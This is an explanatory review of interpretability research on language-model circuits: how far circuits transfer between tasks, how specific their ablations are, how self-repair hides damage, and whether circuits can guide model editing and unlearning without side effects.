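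Scoring only the beginning of an answer can be misleading too. In one of Kisako and colleagues' tasks, the model must output the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The right answer is "2 * 5", but the main experiments score only the first token, "2". In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories scored 0.40 or 0.41 on this arithmetic task, compared with 0.51 for the task's own circuit. The arithmetic circuit scored at most 0.07 on the other three tasks.

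Kisako and colleagues then rescored the circuits in Qwen3-8B on the complete answer. The scores of the three language circuits fell, but the score of a fourth circuit, for finding the main word of a phrase, did not. This suggests that scoring only the first token had made unrelated circuits look better than they were. The team did not search for new circuits using the complete answer, so the circuits may still be partly biased towards the first token.

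Dividing by the score of the task's own circuit can exaggerate transfer further. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for categories scored 0.26 on choosing the first term to calculate, while that task's own circuit scored 0.24. Both scores are poor, but the ratio of 1.08 shows only that the category circuit scored higher. Kisako and colleagues therefore publish the scores before division and warn that small denominators can inflate the result.

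A circuit can also score high on a task that the model usually gets wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scored 0.80 on word problems, compared with 0.99 for the word-problem circuit, but the intact model answers only 36.8% of these problems correctly. The score is based on the model's preference between two answers, one for each version of the problem, and a circuit can reproduce that preference even when the model would prefer a third, wrong answer.

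### Evidence for a shared method

The transfer between sums in digits and sums in words is harder to explain away, because the circuits are the same size and the right answers are different tokens, such as "27" and "twenty". In the Llama model and all three Qwen models, each task's circuit recovered at least 87% as much on the other task as that task's own circuit did. Gemma-2-2B was less consistent, with 63% in one direction.

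The spelling-out task is a useful comparison because it uses the same sums but requires no calculation. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scored only 41% as high as the spelling-out circuit. Reading the numbers can therefore explain some of the transfer between the two kinds of sum, but probably not all of it. The model seems to calculate in much the same way whether the sum is in digits or in words, which is reasonable to expect of an arithmetic circuit.

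Kisako and colleagues found no such common method for parsing, which means working out how the parts of an expression fit together. They paired the task about "6 + 2 * 5" with one about short sentences. The two require comparable structures, since "many students study" groups its first two words together while "students often study" groups its last two. But in Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. A model may therefore use different circuits for two tasks that a linguist would find obviously similar.

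The main case for circuit reuse between tasks that look different comes from Merullo and colleagues, who compared IOI with a coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium. A typical prompt in that task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. One solved example comes first to show the model what kind of answer to give.

The model begins both tasks by detecting a repeated word, which is "John" in IOI and "pencil" in the colour task. It ends both by using mover heads to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The middle step differs. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil to the last position and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the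 question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give.

The two circuits had 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues did not run the IOI circuit alone on the colour task, so the 78% overlap does not measure how well that circuit transfers. Because it lacks the content gatherers, the IOI circuit would probably have difficulty identifying which object the question was about.

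Merullo and colleagues tested whether the missing part of the IOI circuit would work in the colour task if they activated it. The intact model always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

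The gain in accuracy is less impressive because the experimenters had to know the wrong answers to set where the heads attended. The negative mover head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers should raise accuracy almost automatically. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

The response of the mover heads is better evidence. Merullo and colleagues did not change these heads, but the heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is predicted by the IOI account, in which the inhibition heads act by redirecting the mover heads. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The experiment is therefore evidence that the link from inhibition to copying works in both tasks, though the model does not use it well for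 colours without intervention.

This pair is not typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that its strategy resembled IOI's. They also examined two tasks with less in common. Three of the 18 components in the circuit for year ranges were also in the IOI circuit, and four were in the colour circuit. The year-range circuit relies heavily on MLP blocks to compare numbers, while the other two depend mostly on attention heads. Four of the 16 components in the circuit for naming a country's capital were also in both the IOI and colour circuits. All four were mover heads, so the reuse was mostly in the final copying step.

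The overlap between IOI and colours also doesn't persist in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on both tasks, although they were not among the most important heads for colours. In the 2025 study of newer models, the circuits for IOI, coloured objects and object tracking had an average overlap of 0.27, well above the median of 0.11. But they formed a much less distinct group when Hanna and colleagues measured transfer.

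A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so a search may select different ones for different tasks. Comparing lists of heads would then understate how much the tasks have in common.

### The same task in images and text

Swapping parts between two circuits can reveal shared functions that their lists of components do not show. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. One task was to count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The others involved arithmetic, the order of objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

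They divided each circuit into three parts by position in the prompt: the picture or the text describing it, the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer. They then compared the circuits for the two forms and adjusted the overlap so that randomly chosen circuits would score 0. On average, the circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero for the picture or description, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer.

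The 12% is surprising because the wording of the question was almost identical in both forms. To test whether the different components did different work, Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the image and text circuits. Both circuits remained highly faithful on average, and the same was true when they swapped the answer parts. When they swapped the parts that processed the picture or description, faithfulness dropped to the level of a random replacement.

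The random replacements had the same number of components as the parts they replaced, so size alone does not explain the successful exchanges. The models appear to have several sets of components that can process a question, just as GPT-2 small has several sets of edges that can do IOI. But Nikankin and colleagues average the two directions of each exchange, which could hide a moderate difference between them. Such a difference would not be surprising, because the image circuits contained 15% of the model's components, compared with 7% for the others.

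The circuit transfers only partly in this experiment. Two parts are interchangeable and one does not carry over at all, so a low score for the whole circuit would not have shown where the difference lay. Locating the difference led to a practical improvement. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's representation of an image comes to resemble its representation of the matching text only in later layers, after the model has already passed on much of the information. They copied these later representations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. Doing the same with text prompts gave a smaller gain in 79% of cases, which suggests the extra processing alone was not the main reason for the improvement.

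## Removing a circuit and measuring the damage to unrelated tasks

A circuit that cannot perform an unrelated task may still contain a part that the model needs for that task, so low transfer does not show that removing the circuit would leave the task unharmed. Researchers check this with removal tests, in which they ablate the circuit and look for side effects on other tasks.

### Six circuits deleted from five models

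Li and Subramani ran removal tests on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were Addition (adding two-digit numbers), Boolean Logic (evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"), IOI, and three multiple-choice tasks. Of the multiple-choice tasks, CopyColors has questions about the colour of an object described in a passage, and ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have science exam questions.

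For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. Ablating every part in turn would take one run of the model per part, so they estimated the effects with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. The top-scoring 10% of parts made up an example's circuit, and the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits made up the task's circuit. They then set every part of the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions from each task. They ran this procedure first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and then with single MLP neurons, which left the heads intact.

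They also measured consistency, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For components, the median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%. A neuron-level task circuit therefore leaves out about 95% of the neurons that scored highly on a typical example. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but the task circuits have about 2,200 on average.

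Components are highly consistent partly because there are so few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has only 26, and the circuit EAP-IG finds for an example has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are usually MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, an overlap of 0.69, even if they come from unrelated tasks. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical. EAP-IG puts nearly every MLP block into every circuit, so circuits drawn at random from all the components, which would overlap by only about 0.05, are the wrong comparison.

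Neuron-level circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, apart from the two ARC tasks, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

### The specificity gap

If a circuit is specific to its task, deleting it should hurt that task more than deleting some other task's circuit does. The specificity gap measures the difference:

gap for task A = (accuracy A loses without its own circuit) − (average accuracy A loses without another task's circuit)

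Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right when intact and 20% without its Addition circuit. Removing each of the other five circuits in turn leaves addition accuracy at 60%, 80%, 50%, 70% and 65%. Accuracy falls 70 points without the Addition circuit and an average of 25 points without one of the others, a gap of 45 points.

The next table gives the gaps that Li and Subramani found, in percentage points, averaged over the six tasks.

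| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With component circuits found by EAP-IG, deleting a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task no more than deleting another task's circuit. With RelP, deleting the task's own circuit did more damage by an average of 5.4 points, but this gap was about 13 points in the Gemma models and about zero in the other three. Neuron-level circuits had a clear gap in every model.

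Deleting a circuit can reduce accuracy on other tasks even when it reduces accuracy on the circuit's own task much more. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting a task's own EAP-IG neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on Addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Deleting another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks, although the average circuit contained less than 1% of the model's neurons.

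These averages also mix deletions of very different sizes. In the same model, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors has nearly 6,900. The gap isn't adjusted for size, so it may understate how specific the small circuits are.

Using zeros as the baseline does not explain the difference between components and neurons. With averages instead, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. These gaps are slightly larger than with zeros, as one would expect if zeros also destroy constant signals that many tasks rely on.

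### When every deletion wrecks the model

The gap can be zero because two tasks depend on the same parts to the same degree, or because each deletion does so much damage that the model performs at chance. In the second case, the gap would be zero even if the circuits had quite different functions.

The component circuits are large enough to make this a serious possibility. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for Addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. The circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks, so deleting any one of these circuits removes at least half of the model's MLP blocks.

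An earlier version of the study used a different scoring method and a stricter rule for which parts recur. It tested circuits drawn from the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of parts in Llama-3.2-3B. At every size, deleting the ARC Challenge circuit lowered performance on that task by 40 or 41 points, and deleting the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 38 to 41 points on average. Performance on addition fell 99 points in every case. Deletions several times larger did little further damage, so the smallest had probably already left the model unable to do either task.

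The RelP results suggest the same thing. Based on the published circuit sizes and their share of MLP blocks, the average RelP circuit contains about a third of the blocks in the Gemma models and two thirds or more in the other three. Only the Gemma models, which lost fewer blocks, had a gap. Overlap between tasks cannot explain this difference because it is similar in all five models, at roughly 0.35 to 0.4, though the Gemma models may differ from the others in some further way.

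Neuron-level circuits also become less specific as they grow. When Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the average gaps fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points and from 26.8 to 14.8 points. The average overlap between tasks never rose above 0.12, so deleting shared neurons was not the main cause of the extra damage to other tasks.

Most of the 5% component circuits in the appendix still showed no gap, but at that size the Llama-3.2-3B circuit for Addition still included all 28 MLP blocks. At 1%, an example's circuit has only 3 components in the Gemma models, 7 in the Llama models and 12 in Qwen3-4B. Removing these smaller circuits revealed a gap for Addition in most models. The other tasks showed no consistent gap, so excessive damage may not fully explain their results.

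The earlier version also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts that only one circuit had. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting the parts in the Addition circuit but not the other task's circuit reduced accuracy by about 83 points on Addition and about 18 on other tasks. Deleting the parts found only in the other task's circuit generally did little damage to either task. So some components matter especially for Addition, but deleting the whole circuit hides this. The difference between the damage to a task and the damage to other tasks was much smaller for the ARC tasks and CopyColors.

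Heavy deletions also undermine the matched random control behind the necessity score. No matching set exists for Addition in Llama-3.2-3B, because the circuit includes every MLP block. In Gemma 2 2B, the Addition circuit includes all but two of the 26 MLP blocks. A high necessity score in these cases may show only that MLP blocks matter more than the components the control removed. Where a matched control is possible, deleting it can do nearly as much damage as deleting the circuit. RelP's component circuits had an average necessity of 0.11, meaning that the extra accuracy lost by deleting them instead of a random set was only 11% of the intact model's accuracy. Necessity averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG's component circuits, and 0.49 and 0.50 for the neuron circuits, where a matched control is easy to find.

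The component results therefore support the practical conclusion that deleting these circuits ruins most of what the model does. These results are weak evidence that the tasks use the shared blocks in the same way.

The scoring methods also disagree too much to support a stronger conclusion. Even in the two Llama models, where their scores agreed most, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks often overlapped more than that.

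### Did reordering the answers create the overlap?

All three multiple-choice tasks alter the prompt in the same way, by reordering the answers so that a different letter is correct. Both versions of an ARC question depend on the same scientific fact, so a search that keeps only what differs between them may miss the parts of the model that recall the fact and mostly find the parts that connect the right answer to its letter. CopyColors also requires connecting the answer to its letter, so the three circuits could overlap even if the model finds the answers in different ways.

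Some of the results fit this explanation. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, well above the typical figure for that method. The ARC tasks also have by far the most similar neuron-level circuits, but they share subject matter as well as format.

The low neuron-level overlap between CopyColors and ARC is weak evidence that the two tasks use separate neurons, because their circuits differ too much in size for the Jaccard index to be high. In Gemma 2 2B, even if all of the roughly 170 neurons for ARC Challenge were among the 6,900 for CopyColors, the index would be only about 0.025.

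But the altered prompts can't be the main reason that component circuits overlap. Boolean Logic and IOI are not multiple choice and have different kinds of altered prompts, yet their EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models were identical. A cleaner test of the ARC tasks would change the question so that a different answer became correct, while keeping the answers in the same order. If the ARC and CopyColors circuits then overlapped less, the reordering would explain some of their original overlap.

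### Smaller units and smaller deletions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even neurons may be too coarse a unit for isolating one task. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. Li and Subramani repeated their tests in Gemma 2 2B, treating 425,984 of these features as the model's parts.

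The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, but were no more specific. The average EAP-IG gap, as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Deleting another task's feature circuit did about as much harm as deleting its neuron circuit.

The removal was incomplete because an autoencoder does not reproduce the activations exactly. The experiment kept the unexplained remainder, which accounted for between 6% and 53% of the variation depending on the layer, at its original value. That remainder may still have contained some of the information that a deleted feature carried.

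The feature experiment also explains why IOI had no gap in this model. Deleting the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but deleting the features that scored highest on each individual example made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from one sentence to the next. Requiring parts to recur therefore excluded the most important ones. Boolean Logic had no gap because the intact model was already close to guessing, with 51% accuracy on a question with two possible answers.

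Deleting a much smaller share of a larger model does less damage to other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated effect and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

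| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Both columns exclude the task the neurons came from, so the first column also shows side effects. These were large for related tasks and small for unrelated ones. The neurons were more specific to a family of tasks than to a single task. Overlap was also higher within a domain, averaging 12.9%, than between domains, where it averaged 3.0%.

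The models' errors also matched the function of the deleted neurons. Models without the language neurons mostly reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes, while those without the physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

Shared vocabulary could explain part of this, since the social tasks all mention people and feelings. To test that explanation, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Only models that could do the tasks separated those three.

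Several differences could explain why removing a circuit damaged unrelated tasks less here than in Li and Subramani's experiments. The models were at least six times larger and lost a smaller share of their neurons. The main experiment also replaced activations with their values on an altered prompt, which is less disruptive than setting them to zero, although Han and colleagues report similar results with zeros and averages. Finally, half of Li and Subramani's tasks are multiple choice, so deleting "another task's circuit" often meant deleting the circuit for a similar task.

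### Groups of features that mostly spare other tasks

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, made still more selective deletions in Gemma 2 2B. They ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" and recorded the most active sparse features in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers into connected groups if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt. They then identified the groups that represented a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

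The intact model answered every question correctly. The next table shows its accuracy after Deng and colleagues set the chosen groups to zero.

| Groups removed from | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

When the removed groups came from the same task, the test excluded questions that used the removed concept or relation. The 100% in the first cell therefore means that the model could, for example, lose its features for China and still answer questions about other countries. These groups are narrower than a circuit for a whole task.

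The exception is verb transformation, which includes giving a verb's past tense, its antonym or its first letter. Removing its feature groups reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%. These groups were also the least reliable for steering the model towards a different answer. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such broad relations better than specialised groups of features.

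The way Deng and colleagues chose features made selective deletions more likely. Before looking for groups, they discarded every feature active on more than 1% of the words and word pieces in a large collection of text. In preliminary experiments, removing such common features had made the model's output incoherent. They also chose the final groups by hand, based on how removing them changed the model's answers. The results show that selective deletions are possible in this model, but they don't show that a search for everything a task needs would find such a selective set.

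This helps explain the contrast with the feature circuits above, which came from the same model and a similar set of features. Li and Subramani kept common features if they scored highly, and deleting another task's circuit reduced most tasks' accuracy by more than a quarter. The experiments also used different tasks and selected features differently, so the common features may not explain the whole contrast. Repeating one experiment with and without the common features would show how much they contribute.

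### How later parts hide the damage

A second task may use the deleted circuit even if its accuracy holds up after the deletion, because later parts of the model can make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and the backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated an entire attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

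Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the logit of the right word falls when the head is ablated. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to that logit, ignoring anything later parts of the model do with the output. If nothing compensates, and no later part needs the head, ablating it should lower the logit by that amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

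They found self-repair in many late heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, through the same amplification that can make a pruned circuit look better than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They advise against zero ablation because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

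Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right word's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. When the head is ablated, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron appears to compensate for the missing head, although all it has done is stop subtracting.

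Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Instead of just deleting that signal, they adjusted it in steps. A setting of λ = 1 left it unchanged, 0 removed it and −1 reversed it. They then measured how much later parts contributed to the right answer at each step. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

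contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone, which offsets the loss by 3. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay constant until the signal became weak enough, and then rise.

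Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach behaved the same way, all with a negative γ.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The newer result is strong evidence for one, but only for two kinds of question. The two studies' findings on normalisation also differ. Ahmad and colleagues found that it could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

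On either account, later parts of the model can compensate when a circuit is removed, so accuracy on a second task may stay high even if the intact model uses that circuit for it. Some of the small losses between domains that Han and colleagues found could be underestimates for this reason. Self-repair can make the specificity gap too small if it happens on the circuit's own task, or too large if it happens on other tasks.

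Compensated damage can count as no damage if the goal is only to keep the other tasks working, at least on the prompts tested. It does matter when the goal is to learn which tasks use a circuit, because a task may use the deleted circuit even if other parts make up for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes how to find this hidden dependence by making the first deletion and then looking for parts whose own removal now matters more than before.

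Self-repair cannot explain the missing gap in component circuits, because deleting them caused plenty of damage. It may also be weaker when a whole circuit is removed than when a single head is, since removing the circuit can also remove some of the parts that would compensate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups to circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It removed a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then searched the rest of the model for a replacement, using the method that had found the original. In all four models, the best replacement had a faithfulness near zero. The search could have missed a larger or more diffuse backup, but it found no compact one.

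### Failure to isolate the task, or useful reuse

Shared parts may mean that the search failed to isolate the task. If so, a circuit made mostly of parts that every task needs tells us more about what keeps the model running than about how the model adds numbers. Li and Subramani lean towards this view of component circuits because whole MLP blocks do many jobs at once.

Zero ablation makes this worse because it deletes a block's whole output, while the search selects the block only for the part that differs between ordinary and altered prompts. Even if the search was right about the block's role in the task, the deletion removes much more than that, so damage to unrelated tasks is not evidence against the circuit as an explanation of the contrast between the prompts.

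The alternative is that the model reuses parts because they are useful in more than one task. Li and Subramani also take this possibility seriously, noting that reuse may help models generalise to new tasks. Merullo and colleagues interpreted the heads shared by IOI and the coloured-objects task this way. If a model has one mechanism for copying a word, a correct circuit for each task that involves copying should include it, and deleting it should harm all of those tasks.

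The pattern of damage can help distinguish these readings. If tasks share a mechanism, deleting it should reduce performance on the tasks that need it and leave others largely intact, as Han and colleagues found across their four domains. If the circuit consists of components that every task depends on, or if the deletion is too large, performance should fall by a similar amount on all tasks, as it did when Li and Subramani deleted component circuits.

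Both kinds of sharing can occur in the same circuit. Li and Subramani looked at what the three attention heads shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B attend to from the end of the prompt. One gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is the same in every prompt. It behaves like a known type of head that attends there when it has nothing to retrieve. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt, concentrating on the digits in Addition, the words "true" and "false" in Boolean Logic, and the names in IOI. This looks like a general way of collecting the information a task depends on. The third divides its attention between the marker and the body of the prompt, where it attends more to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks.

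Attention patterns alone do not prove what the heads do, and the 14 shared MLP blocks have no attention patterns. To test whether two tasks use a block in the same way, an experimenter could remove only the part of the block's output that differs between one task's ordinary and altered prompts, then measure the model's performance on the other task. A drop in performance would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a drop caused by deleting the whole block.

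## Using circuits to edit a model without side effects

A circuit can correctly explain how a model does one task even if deleting it damages the model's performance on others. But that damage is a serious fault in an edit, because someone who removes a harmful behaviour or an outdated fact wants the rest of the model to keep working.

### What an edit has to achieve

The goal of an edit that removes something can be written as two conditions:

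accuracy lost on the target task ≥ g

accuracy lost on each other task ≤ ε

Here g is the drop the editor wants, such as 80 points, and ε is the largest side effect they will tolerate, such as 2 points. If the edit replaces one answer with another, the first condition applies to how often the model gives the new answer.

Some researchers combine the two conditions into one score. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, study unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data, and score each attempt as the gain in forgetting minus the collateral damage. With such a score, a large gain can offset a large side effect. An edit that removes 80 points from the target and 30 from another task would score 50, and one that removes 45 and 1 would score 44. The first edit would rank higher, even though its side effect far exceeds a tolerance of 2 points.

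*Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) handles a series of removal requests and includes a recovery step that goes ahead only if the loss of retained abilities stays within a preset limit. The limit also has to apply to the total loss across the series, since ten edits that each lower a score by 1 point may together lower it by 10.

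An edit's side effects also depend on how much of a shared component it changes. Li and Subramani warn that rewriting a whole weight matrix may affect many behaviours, because their task circuits shared many components. They think the warning applies less directly to methods that adjust only one direction (a particular combination of values) in a component's activations.

### Removing gender from a classifier

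Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a circuit to remove a classifier's unwanted reliance on gender. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right using gender alone, and nothing in the labels showed that this was a mistake.

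Their procedure, SHIFT, first finds the sparse features that the classifier's accuracy depends on, in this case 67. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature most and the words whose probability it changes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. An optional last step trains the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

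They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignored gender and always got the profession right would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
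| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting the features slightly lowered accuracy on people who fit the training pattern, which the averages don't show. The test set is balanced, so the first two columns together give the accuracy on people who fit the pattern and on people who don't. For male professors and female nurses, who fit it, accuracy fell from about 99% to 92.5%, and further training raised it to about 95%. For male nurses and female professors, accuracy rose from about 25% to 84.5%. Some of the deleted features had therefore been helping with people who fit the pattern, though perhaps only by revealing their gender.

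SHIFT depended on parts that a person could interpret. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons to remove, the classifier's predictions matched gender 73.2% of the time.

A classifier performs only one task, so it is easier to edit than a language model. A feature for female-associated language is irrelevant to telling nurses from professors, but deleting it may impair a language model's ability to choose between "he" and "she". The table gives accuracies only for biographies, so it cannot show whether the same 55 deletions would be safe in a model that people also use to write text.

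### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

SHIFT deletes the parts that its search finds. Much early research on changing facts similarly assumed that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer. The choice of layer came from causal tracing. This test adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

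Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, used ROME to replace it at various layers, and compared the tracing results with the success of the edits. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

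Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no better at predicting whether an edit would spare similar facts.

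They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. Researchers use tracing to find which activations carry a fact, but to edit the model they need to know which change to the weights will alter the answer. A good explanation can therefore be a poor guide to editing, and a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

Some kinds of localisation may still help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing mostly finds parts that turn a fact into an answer, and misses the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. They located the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations and noting where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned three models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport, restricting the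 changes to the lookup layers, traced parts or random parts with the same number of weights.

Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere. They were also harder to undo. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits to traced parts, compared with about 20% after edits to lookup layers. Side effects differed less, with the other methods changing neighbouring facts only slightly more often on a second set of facts.

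Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it matters which weights an edit changes. In one, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues trained models to memorise the personal details of invented people, and let the training on each person's details change only certain weights. This let them score whether an unlearning method altered the right weights, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it made the model forget the addresses well. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915, removed the addresses about as well, and preserved more of the other personal details. Models edited this way also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's data.

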